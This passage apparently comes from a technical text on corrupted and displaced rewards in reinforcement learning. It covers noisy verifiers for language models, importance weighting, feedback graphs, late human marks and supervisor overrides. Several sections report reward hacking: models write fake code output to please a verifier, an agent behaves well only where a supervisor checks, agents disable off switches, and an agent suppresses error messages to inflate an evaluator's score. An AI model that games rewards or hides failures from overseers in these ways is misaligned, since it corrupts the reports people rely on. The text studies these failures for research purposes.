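The correction increases the noise, because dividing by 1 − e0 − e1 multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − e0 − e1)², which is about 1.6 when both rates are 0.1 and 25 when both are 0.4. If the rates add up to 1, right and wrong answers pass equally often and no correction is possible. If they add up to more than 1, the formula reverses the marks, which is correct as long as the designer's rates are accurate.

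Wang, Liu and Li (2020) brought this formula from supervised learning into reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. For rewards with more than two levels, they replace the division with the inverse of a matrix that lists how often each true reward turns into each observed one. They prove that Q-learning on the corrected rewards still converges to the best policy. Their upper bound on the data it needs grows by a factor of one over the square of the matrix's determinant. For a pass mark, this is the same 1/(1 − e0 − e1)².

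If e0 and e1 are the same for every action, a one-step task doesn't need the correction, because the average mark still rises with q. But the errors also shift the average reward, which can matter when episodes vary in length. In CartPole, a simulation in which the learner balances a pole on a cart, every step earns +1, up to a total of 200. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. If more than half the rewards are changed, the average reward per step is negative and the learner does best by dropping the pole.

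DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, averaged 17 steps on the corrupted rewards at a noise level of 0.7, the highest in Wang and colleagues' score tables. With the correction and known error rates, it averaged 186. At a noise level of 0.1, it averaged 187 steps without the correction and 200 with it.

They also trained PPO on five Atari games. The correction raised the total score by 70 per cent at a noise level of 0.1, by 120 per cent at 0.3 and by 757 per cent at 0.7. These totals add up raw points, so the highest-scoring games dominate them. The gains were uneven, and in Alien, at the lowest noise level, the corrected learner scored slightly less than the uncorrected one (1,737 against 1,835).

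### Error rates that depend on the action

A scorer may make more mistakes about some actions than others. Suppose a language model can answer in a plain or a confident style, and the scorer passes half of the wrong answers that sound confident.

| Style | Truly right | e0 | e1 | Pass rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Confident | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

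The confident answers are right less often but pass more often, so training on the raw marks favours them. The correction restores the true order, giving (0.74 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.60 for the confident answers and (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70 for the others.

The designer has to use a separate rate for each style. If the model uses each style half the time, the reviewer passes 33 per cent of all wrong answers. Correcting every mark with that rate gives 0.58 for plain answers and 0.72 for confident ones, which is still the wrong order. Using one formula stretches and shifts all the marks alike, so it cannot change which style scores higher.

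Even with the right rates, the designer needs about 620 answers in each style for the difference of 10 percentage points to be twice its standard error, compared with 180 if the marks were accurate. She also needs enough trusted checks within each style to estimate its rates.

### Language models and random verifier errors

Developers often train language models on pass marks from a verifier, a program that compares the model's answer with a reference answer or runs its code against tests. Verifiers reject some right answers and pass some wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which over 38 per cent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were right. They also cite tests in which language models acting as judges passed 35 to 67 per cent of wrong answers that opened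 with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. The opening phrase works like the confident style in the example above.

In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's marks. The result, called the answer's advantage, replaces the reward r in the policy-gradient update.

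Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do to this process. In their simplest model, p is the probability of a wrong answer, σ the standard deviation of the marks and η the step size. Training then changes p at the rate:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)², where J = 1 − e0 − e1

Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, errors in the reward change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

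They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems while randomly flipping the verifier's marks. Before training, the model solved about 13 per cent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| e0 | e1 | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
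| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of J, as predicted. The claim about where training ends up remains untested, because every run stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind.

The equation can explain why the two rows with J = 0.3 differ. When 87 per cent of answers are wrong, σ is about 0.19 if the errors are all false negatives and 0.44 if they are all false positives. The verifier with only false negatives should therefore train the model about 2.3 times as fast at first. Rad and colleagues instead point to their result that wrong answers eventually die out faster when there are no false negatives, but that result favours the verifier with only false positives, which did worse.

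Correcting for random errors is harder to justify here. GRPO's normalisation removes any constant offset or scale factor from a group's marks, so it also cancels the correction if every answer gets the same e0 and e1. Cai and colleagues point this out and apply their two corrections after normalisation. One is the formula above, and the other gives a pass a weight of e1 and a fail a weight of e1 − 1.

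The second correction is the raw mark minus the constant 1 − e1. Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, so this correction gives the same average update as raw marks. The formula above changes only the average update's size. If the corrected models do better, the cause must therefore be something other than the removal of bias, such as lower variance or the absence of the usual normalisation.

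The gains were large in one test. Cai and colleagues gave their verifier a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 per cent on six sets of mathematics problems before training, 17.6 after training on the raw marks, and 31 to 32 after training with either correction. But right answers were more likely to pass than wrong ones in both formats, so according to the theory of Rad and colleagues, training on the raw marks should also have improved the model. A run with raw marks, a constant baseline and no normalisation would show how much of the gain came from the correction itself.

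### Systematic verifier errors

A model can learn to attract systematic errors, because they depend on what it writes, but not random ones, which are equally likely for every wrong answer. In the example with two styles, J is 0.8 for plain answers and 0.4 for confident ones, so it stays positive throughout training. But as the model moves from an equal mix to only confident answers, the pass rate rises from 70 to 74 per cent while the share of right answers falls from 65 to 60 per cent.

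In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums whose answers they could all check, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained the language models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for up to 500 steps. With an accurate verifier, both models' accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent.

Random verifier errors slowed training but made little difference to the final result, even when a fifth of the wrong answers passed or half of the right ones failed. Systematic false negatives had much the same effect, because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the verifier failed every answer that its language detector classified as English. Both models first learned to avoid that classification, Qwen by answering in Chinese and OLMo by inserting repeated English words, and then learned to do the arithmetic.

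Models trained with systematic false positives levelled off at a lower accuracy than models trained with an accurate verifier. When the verifier passed any answer within a certain relative distance of the correct one, by about step 50 nearly all wrong answers were passing. Right answers passed too, so J was close to zero and learning stalled.

In another test, the verifier passed every answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of otherwise sensible working, and accuracy again levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. For answers that contain the word, e0 is 1 and e1 is 0, so the correction formula divides by zero and only a different source of marks can help.

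Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated from the true marks, of the answers that contain a pattern. A positive value means that these answers are right more often than the rest. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token patterns instead of single words. Common patterns led to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive, while rare patterns with a negative value tended to disappear during training. A designer who suspects that a verifier favours some pattern can estimate the pattern's frequency and conditional advantage before training, if she has trusted marks for a sample of answers.

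One of Egashira and colleagues' tests comes close to the slipped scoring device. They halved the range of accepted wrong answers and put all of it on one side of the correct answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate than with the full range, especially OLMo. An exact answer still passed, but it lay at the edge of the accepted range, so a small error in one direction failed. A model that can't yet calculate exactly therefore does better by aiming at the middle of the range, which is to one side of the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues similarly suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models towards over- or underestimating. A designer who compared the verifiers by their average error rate at the start would have chosen the worse one.

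Switching to the accurate verifier for one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but only delayed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required using the accurate verifier every second step. In most cases the models kept the behaviour that triggered false passes and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then passed everything and had no further effect, so the models learned from the accurate one.

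### Wrong answer keys

A verifier that works perfectly still rewards the wrong answer if its answer key is wrong. For that problem, right answers always fail, so e1 is 1, and J is below zero if the model ever gives the answer in the key. The scored target is now that wrong answer, just as the slipped device moved the target to 10.

Several earlier studies reported that language models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data behind one of these claims. They found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Some of these problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

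They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower on mathematics tests than the same model trained with correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. With 10 per cent of keys wrong, the loss was 1.5 points. These results fit with the mild effects of random flips, because a flipped mark can go either way on each attempt at a problem, whereas a wrong key penalises the right answer every time.

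The wrong keys in this experiment were the model's own mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as keys instead, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. GRPO's normalisation may have contributed to this by giving lucky guesses a strong influence on the model. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match a random key, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for each passing answer in an evenly divided group.

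Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms with half the keys wrong, including the second of the corrections by Cai and colleagues. None did clearly better than ordinary GRPO, and on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, all scored more than 3 points lower than training with correct keys. A correction with one pair of error rates can't help here, since it would have to reverse the marks only on problems with wrong keys.

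Wrong keys are common in some real datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 per cent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

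## Crediting the reward to the action it scored

Once the designer has measured b, she can credit the result of a shot aimed at angle a to the angle a − b, which is ten degrees lower on the slipped device. Any error in her estimate of b shifts the learner's final aim by the same number of degrees.

This relabelling is enough for some learners, such as one that keeps a hit rate for each aim and picks the aim with the highest rate. It is not enough for a policy-gradient learner. Suppose the learner's policy is a bell curve with mean m and a spread of 4 degrees, and the training program changes the update only by replacing a with a − 10. The credited aims are then ten degrees below m on average, so at first nearly every hit pulls m down, and m ends up near −12 instead of 0. A shot aimed at −12 hits the intended target less than 2 per cent of the time. The update fails because the policy-gradient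 formula is correct only if the credited actions occur as often as the policy would choose them.

### Three ways to apply the correction

The designer can leave the training program unchanged, let an uncorrected learner train until it settles at 10, then subtract 10 from every aim it produces. But this fails if the policy can't represent the displaced aims. Suppose a gun fires at targets at various distances and uses the rule "aim = k × distance", where k is the only adjustable number. If the right aims follow this rule, the displaced aims are k × distance + 10, which no value of k can produce. The learner settles on a compromise value of k, so subtracting 10 from its aims doesn't give the right ones.

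Alternatively, the program can add the shift before each shot. It draws an aim from the policy, fires ten degrees higher, and credits the result to the aim it drew. If it draws 0 degrees, it fires at 10, the device scores the shot as if it were fired at 0, and the program credits that score to 0. The average update is the same as with an accurate device, and the policy only has to represent the right aims. After training, the designer removes the shift.

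Both methods send the training shots to the wrong place. A policy centred on 0 with a spread of 4 degrees would hit the intended target with 40 per cent of its shots, but the shift reduces this to 10 per cent. That is fine on a practice range or in a simulator, but not if the learner is setting real prices while it trains. In tasks with several steps, the shifted actions also change what happens next. A robot that steers ten degrees off course during training visits different places, so it may meet situations it has not practised once the designer removes the shift.

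Reweighting avoids this by letting the learner fire where its policy points. The program credits the result to a − b and multiplies the update by a weight w:

θ ← θ + η · w · r · ∇θ log πθ(a − b), where w = πθ(a − b)/πθ(a)

The weight is large when the policy gives a high probability to the credited aim but rarely fires the shot that tests it. Weighting updates this way is called importance sampling, and it makes the average update correct.

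Weighting adds a great deal of noise. For a bell-curve policy with spread σ, the weights average 1 but their squares average exp(b²/σ²), which is about 518 when b is 10 and σ is 4. A shot aimed at the policy's mean gets a weight of 0.04, and one aimed ten degrees above the mean gets a weight of 23. Only about 6 shots in 1,000 are aimed at least ten degrees above the mean, but they carry half of the total weight.

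The variance of the weights is their mean square minus 1. *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this variance using the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows that the variance of a reweighted average of N rewards is at most the mean square weight times the square of the largest possible reward, divided by N. For hits and misses on the slipped device, this bound is 518/N.

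The actual variance in the aiming task is about a tenth of this, because the shots with the largest weights mostly miss. The learner still needs about 20,000 reweighted shots to estimate the true hit rate of a policy centred on 0 with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With an accurate device, it would need about 100.

| Spread of the policy | Mean square weight for b = 10° |
|---|---|
| 2° | 72 billion |
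| 4° | 518 |
| 5° | 55 |
| 10° | 2.7 |
| 20° | 1.3 |

Reweighting is therefore practical when the displacement is no larger than the policy's spread. But policies usually narrow as they improve, so the noise grows as the learner approaches the target. The weights also multiply over several steps. For three independent steps with a spread of 4 degrees, the mean square of the combined weight is 518³, or about 139 million.

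Programmers can cap the largest weights, but this brings back some of the bias. In the aiming task, a cap of 10 removes nearly half of the total weight. All of the removed weight comes from credited aims above a cutoff about one degree below the policy's mean, so the learner undervalues those aims and settles below the target.

### Which actions the learner can value

All three methods depend on a coverage condition. For every action the learner needs to value, it must be allowed some action that the device scores as that one. Suppose a mechanical stop prevents the gun from turning more than 8 degrees either way. The device scores the permitted shots as aims between −18 and −2. The best of these is −2, with a true hit rate of 49 per cent. The gun can aim at 0, where the true hit rate is 55 per cent, but the learner never gets a result for 0 because it would have to fire at 10 to get one.

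If the gun has a limited range, the learner loses as many degrees at one end as the device has slipped. A gun that turns through a full circle doesn't have this problem, because every direction is ten degrees below some other direction.

A policy can technically meet the condition and still almost never take some actions. For example, a bell curve gives every aim some probability, but with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, only about 3 shots in 10 million go 10 degrees or more above the mean.

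In tasks with several steps, the learner must also reach a state where the informative action is available. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give the example of a ladder in the middle of a maze. Climbing it takes time and brings little reward, but the whole maze is visible from the top. A learner that reaches such a state with probability p per attempt needs 1/p attempts per visit on average. It may also need many attempts to find the way there.

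### What it costs to learn about one action by taking another

Even when the coverage condition holds, a learner on the slipped device faces a conflict, because it has to fire somewhere else to collect results for its preferred aim. In *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015) calculate how much reward a learner loses to this kind of conflict. They draw each action as a point, with an arrow from action i to action j if taking i reveals the reward of j. In ordinary trial and error, each action's only arrow leads back to itself, but with a displaced reward it leads to a different action.

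They measure the cost as regret, which here means the total reward from always taking the best single action, minus the total that the learner actually earned. The amount depends on how the learner can find out about each action:

- An action is strongly observable if taking it reveals its own reward, or if every other action reveals it.
- An action is weakly observable if at least one action reveals its reward but it doesn't meet the stronger condition.
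- An action is unobservable if nothing reveals its reward.

The least observable action determines how fast regret grows. Suppose a gun can point in K = 10 directions around a full circle, and the device has slipped by one position. Each shot then reveals only the reward of the next direction around the circle, so all ten directions are weakly observable. The right-hand column below gives the regret over T = 1,000,000 shots, ignoring constants and logarithms in the first two rows.

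| What each shot reveals | Growth of regret | Regret over 1,000,000 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | K^(1/2) · T^(1/2) | 3,200 |
| Only its neighbour's reward | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Nothing about one of the directions | T | at least 250,000 |

The K in the second row is the smallest number of actions that together reveal every weakly observable action. On the slipped gun, K is 10 because each direction reveals only one other. The last row applies when the coverage condition fails. The hidden direction could then be the best or the worst, and the learner cannot tell which.

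A simple strategy called explore-then-commit achieves the rate in the second row when each action's average reward stays the same over time. According to a proof sketch in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016), the learner first takes actions at random until it knows every average reward to within ε, which takes about K/ε² rounds. It then takes the best-looking action for the rest of the time and loses at most about ε per round. The total regret is about:

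K/ε² + εT

A smaller ε means more exploration but a better final choice. The two terms balance when ε is (K/T)^(1/3), which is 0.0215 for the gun. The learner then explores for about 21,500 shots, or 2,150 in each direction, and may lose up to about as much afterwards as it could while exploring.

Cleverer strategies can't improve the growth rate. In an ordinary task, the learner can keep testing the two or three best actions by taking them, and it loses little because they are all good. Alon and colleagues prove that a displaced reward removes this option. They construct a task in which the good actions differ by only ε and all the others are as bad as possible. With the slipped gun, for example, every second direction could be good. The learner would then have to fire in a bad direction about 1/ε² times to measure the good direction next to it to within about ε.

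These figures show how the regret grows, but they don't predict it for a particular task. The lower bound that Alon and colleagues prove has a small constant factor, so for this gun it guarantees only that the regret is at least about 80.

With two actions that reveal each other's rewards, the regret grows only as T^(1/2). Each action is revealed by every other action, because there is only one other, so both are strongly observable. *Learning on the Edge* (2022) notes that any graph with two actions is either strongly observable or unobservable. The learner tests one action by taking the other, so a test adds at most the difference between their rewards to the regret. If the difference is large, a few tests are enough to find it, and if it is small, each test adds little. With three or more actions, the learner may have to compare two good actions by taking a third that is far worse than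 either.

Not seeing one's own reward can therefore be harmless. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who chooses one of K places to stand each day. Criminals leave if they see the officer, and in the evening the officer gets a report of every crime committed elsewhere. The officer never learns whether standing in a place prevented a crime there, but the regret grows at the same rate as it would with that information, because standing anywhere else reveals what happens at that spot.

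But one misdirected reward can be enough to make regret grow at the faster rate. In another of their examples, every action reveals its own reward, and one special action also reveals all the others. If one ordinary action stops revealing its own reward, regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2), because the learner can then test that action only by taking the special one.

Later work keeps the same two rates. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2023) extends the analysis to learners that receive a description of the situation before acting, and *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) focuses on faster computation.

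The rates assume that one action's reward carries no information about another's. This is too pessimistic for the original aiming task if the designer knows the shape of the hit-rate curve. A learner that fires only at 0 gets about 4 hits in 100, and that rate depends on how far away the scored target is. Each shot at 0 gives as much information as a reading of the target's position with a standard deviation of about 9 degrees, compared with 6 degrees for a shot aimed at 5. If the learner already knows which side the scored target is on, it can locate the target to within a degree with about 85 shots at 0, without firing at 10.

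This shortcut is sensitive to errors in the assumed curve. If the shots scatter by 5 degrees instead of the assumed 4, the device records between 7 and 8 hits in 100 at an aim of 0. The learner then concludes that the scored target is at 8.7 instead of 10, and places the intended target 1.3 degrees too low.

### When some bias remains

If the designer's correction is off by one degree, the learner loses about 14,000 hits in every million shots, and more practice doesn't reduce this loss.

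Dann and colleagues prove a bound with the same feature for learners that receive extra observations about actions they didn't take. A robot with a camera, for example, might infer from its own move what the same move would have done in a nearby square. Each inference comes with a limit on its possible bias, and the algorithm allows for that limit when it estimates how good an action might be. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, the regret over T episodes of H steps is at most:

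√(MH²T) + √(MH³Tε) + H²Tε

Here ε is the largest bias in any observation, and M is the size of the largest set of state–action pairs in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. If no state–action pair reveals another, M is the total number of pairs.

For one-step episodes with M = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the first term is about 3,200. A bias of 0.01 adds about 300 through the second term and 10,000 through the third, so a bias of one percentage point can cause three times as much loss as all the learning. If the learner knows T in advance, Dann and colleagues let it discard every observation with a bias above 1/√T, here 0.001. This limits the third term to 1,000, but M may rise because the learner has fewer observations.

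Noise in the extra observations does far less damage than bias. *Online learning with noisy side observations* (2026) states its guarantee in terms of an "effective independence number", which measures how much the noisy observations help and never exceeds the number of actions. Poor observations increase this number, but they don't add a loss in every round that more data can't remove.

In Dann and colleagues' setting, the learner can discard observations because it always sees an unbiased result for the action it took. The slipped device provides no such result, so if the designer discards every score that could be biased, she has nothing left to train on. She has to measure b more accurately instead.

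### Marks that arrive late

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes how TAMER, a method of learning from a trainer's live marks, credits each late mark to the step she judged. The learner predicts the mark the trainer would give each action in the current situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Learning to predict marks is supervised learning, so relabelling is enough and the program needs no importance weights.

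To spread the credit over recent steps, the program uses a probability density f(x) for a delay of x seconds. If a step started t₂ seconds before the mark arrived and ended t₁ seconds before it, its credit is:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

A step's credit is the probability that the trainer was judging that step, and the credits of all recent steps add up to 1. The program multiplies each step's predicted mark by its credit and compares the sum with the actual mark. It then adjusts the predictions for each step in proportion to the step's credit.

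Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The car chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge actions one by one. Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a mark arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

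Nineteen people trained cars this way. Knox and Stone compared their cars with two versions of Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learned from the task's own reward. They tuned one version for performance over the first 3 episodes and the other for 20 episodes. On average, the human-trained cars did better than the first version throughout. They did better than the second for the first five episodes and about as well after that.

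Knox and Stone assume that each mark refers to a single step. They accept that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect the effect to be small because several steps share the credit. They didn't try other delay distributions, so their results don't show how much a wrong one would hurt performance.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a robot repeats three moves in the order A, B, C, and the trainer thinks they deserve marks of 3, −2 and −1. The table shows the marks the learner comes to predict under four ways of assigning credit.

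| Who gets the credit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move that the trainer judged | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| The move after it | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Half to each of these two | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| A third to each of three successive moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the credit falls one step too late, the learner prefers B, the worst move. Splitting the credit between two moves puts A first again but ranks C below B. Spreading it over the whole cycle leaves the learner with no preference.

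The result is different if the robot makes the three moves in random order. Credit that always falls one step too late then gives every move an average of 0, because each is equally likely to follow any of the three. The learner gains nothing, but it doesn't learn to prefer B. Splitting the credit over two or three moves that include the right one makes the predictions average out to the correct 3, −2 and −1, although the learner needs more marks. A designer who is unsure of the delay should therefore spread the credit widely enough to cover the true delay, and vary the order of the robot's actions during training.

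She can also slow the task down. Knox and Stone say that trainers can judge individual actions if the steps are several seconds apart. Their participants trained learners to play Tetris at less than one action per second, and the learners did not spread credit across actions. Slowing down is possible in most simulations, though it may change the task, and it isn't an option for a helicopter in flight.

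### When someone overrides the action

Sometimes the score is accurate but the learner doesn't carry out the action its policy chose. For example, a supervisor may take the wheel of a self-driving car, or a damaged motor may turn the wrong way. The designer then has to decide whether to credit the reward to the chosen action or the executed one.

To describe such cases, Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one rule to the Markov decision process. The rule gives the probability of executing each action in each state, given the learner's policy. It can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before deciding whether to intervene. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of the same model, makes explicit that each decision can depend on the state but not on the modification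 of the action.

Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms. Three of them estimate the value of each action in each state, and all three credit the reward to the executed action. They differ in how they estimate what will follow:

- Q-learning adds the value of the best action in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa adds the value of an action drawn from the policy, even if an override would replace it.
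- Empirical Sarsa adds the value of the next action that the learner actually executes.

The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries variations of the whole policy and moves towards those that get the most reward, without crediting individual actions.

If the learner keeps executing every action in every state, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without overrides. A supervisor who always blocks a certain action violates this coverage condition. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action, and in some tasks it has no stable solution. The evolution strategy optimizes reward with the overrides in place.

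To show the difference, Langlois and Everitt built a small task in which the learner chooses between a simulated job and a real one, and gets the one it didn't choose 10 per cent of the time. In either job, it can complete the work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward in the simulated job is 0 for completion and 1 for the exploit, and in the real job it is 2 for completion and 3 for the exploit. Whenever the learner enters the real job, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the learner loses 3 points.

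They also used two grid games from earlier research. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner before it reaches its goal, unless the learner first disables its off switch. In the other, the learner can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then go wrong. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the first task.

| Algorithm | Job chosen | In the simulation | In the real job | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
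|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

In the job task, each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. A policy that chose the real job and always completed it properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well in the simulation, where the supervisor was checking, and exploiting the flaw in the real job. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

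The drawback appears in the grid games, where the algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore both kinds of override. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch is also less reliable than it looks in the table, since individual runs switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to a fixed learning rate.

The designer can get the right behaviour in both games by choosing which action to record. If she records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override, which is what she wants for the off switch. If she records the chosen action, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment's response to that choice, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who checks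 the policy in a simulation.

The same choice arises in the aiming task if the scoring device is accurate but the barrel is bent, so that every shot goes ten degrees higher than the learner chose. If the designer credits the executed aim, the learner learns that the target is at 0, chooses 0, and fires at 10. If she credits the chosen aim, it learns to choose −10 and hits the target. She should credit the chosen aim if the barrel will still be bent when the learner is deployed, and the executed aim if someone will straighten it first. A policy-gradient learner that credits the executed aim also needs importance weights, because the bent barrel changes how often each aim occurs.

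## Human evaluators who score what they believe happened

People who rate an agent's work can only rate what they think it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded a grasp that hadn't happened.

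A trainer who presses the button late still scores a move that the learner made, so a designer can look for it among the last few steps. The evaluators of the robot hand, however, scored a move that the robot never made. To find out what their scores referred to, a designer needs to know what the evaluators saw and how they interpreted it.

### A hidden failure that outscores an honest report

Suppose an agent has to repair two faults in a program. It always repairs the first, and it repairs the second 60 per cent of the time. When the second repair fails, the agent can leave the error message showing and report that half the job is done, or it can suppress the message. By the designer's standard, a full repair is worth 10 and an honestly reported half-repair is worth 3. A half-repair with the message suppressed is worth −2, because someone will rely on a program that is still broken.

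The reviewer sees only whether the program runs without errors. She knows that agents sometimes suppress error messages, so she estimates that a clean run has an 80 per cent chance of being a full repair and a 20 per cent chance of being a suppressed error. She therefore gives every clean run 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6, including those that hide a failure, while an honest half-repair gets 3. The honest report would score higher only if she put the chance of a suppressed error above 58 per cent.

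The evaluator's score is 9.6 too high for a suppressed error, 2.4 too low for a full repair, and correct for an honest half-repair. The displacement therefore varies with the action, unlike the fixed ten degrees in the aiming task. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every clean run would penalise real repairs as much as fake ones.

Her belief may even be accurate when training starts. If the agent at first suppresses three of every eight errors it can't fix, exactly 20 per cent of clean runs hide a failure. Training on her scores then teaches it to suppress all of them, and the share rises to 40 per cent. If she notices and revises her belief, she gives a clean run 5.2, still more than 3.

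### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the general case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the learner trains on that function.

They write s for the full sequence of states the agent passes through and G(s) for its return, the total true reward. The evaluator sees only the observations O(s). From these she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced them, and she values what she sees at its expected return:

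G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′

When the evaluator compares two sequences, the probability that she prefers the first rises with how far its G_obs exceeds the second's. Enough comparisons therefore reveal all the differences in G_obs. The standard method wrongly treats these as differences in G, because it assumes that she saw everything. If the same states always produce the same observations, the method learns G_obs (plus a constant that doesn't matter), and the learner maximises the average of G_obs instead of the average of G. Lang and colleagues call these averages J_obs and J. The same thing happens in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward function.

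The two averages differ by the evaluator's mistakes. If E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the agent's behaviour and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it, then:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The table applies this to the program repairs, with the reviewer's suspicion fixed at 20 per cent.

| When the second repair fails, the agent | J | E⁺ | E⁻ | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
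| Reports the error | 7.2 | 0 | 1.44 | 5.76 |
| Suppresses the error | 5.2 | 3.84 | 1.44 | 7.6 |

Training moves the agent from the first row to the second. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which they define as a rise in both E⁺ and J_obs compared with the best policy. The definition covers the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, not what the agent intends.

In the other failure, which they call overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the agent less (E⁻ falls), but J also falls. Their example is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed, but the student would get less out of the meeting.

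The main theorem compares a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs, and shows that at least one of the two failures must occur. This follows from the equation above. Moving from the second policy to the first raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must rise, which means that E⁺ rises, E⁻ falls, or both.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not solve the problem, as one of their worked examples shows. An agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit, which brings the total to 11 if it works and −4 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation with error messages off. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes the hiding. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, she assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it having stopped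 after the drivers.

She then values the silent log at 1 − p(5 + r), compared with −4 for a failure she can see. Hiding the failure scores better than logging it whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the incentive to hide failures disappears only if she believes that more than five out of six silent logs hide one.

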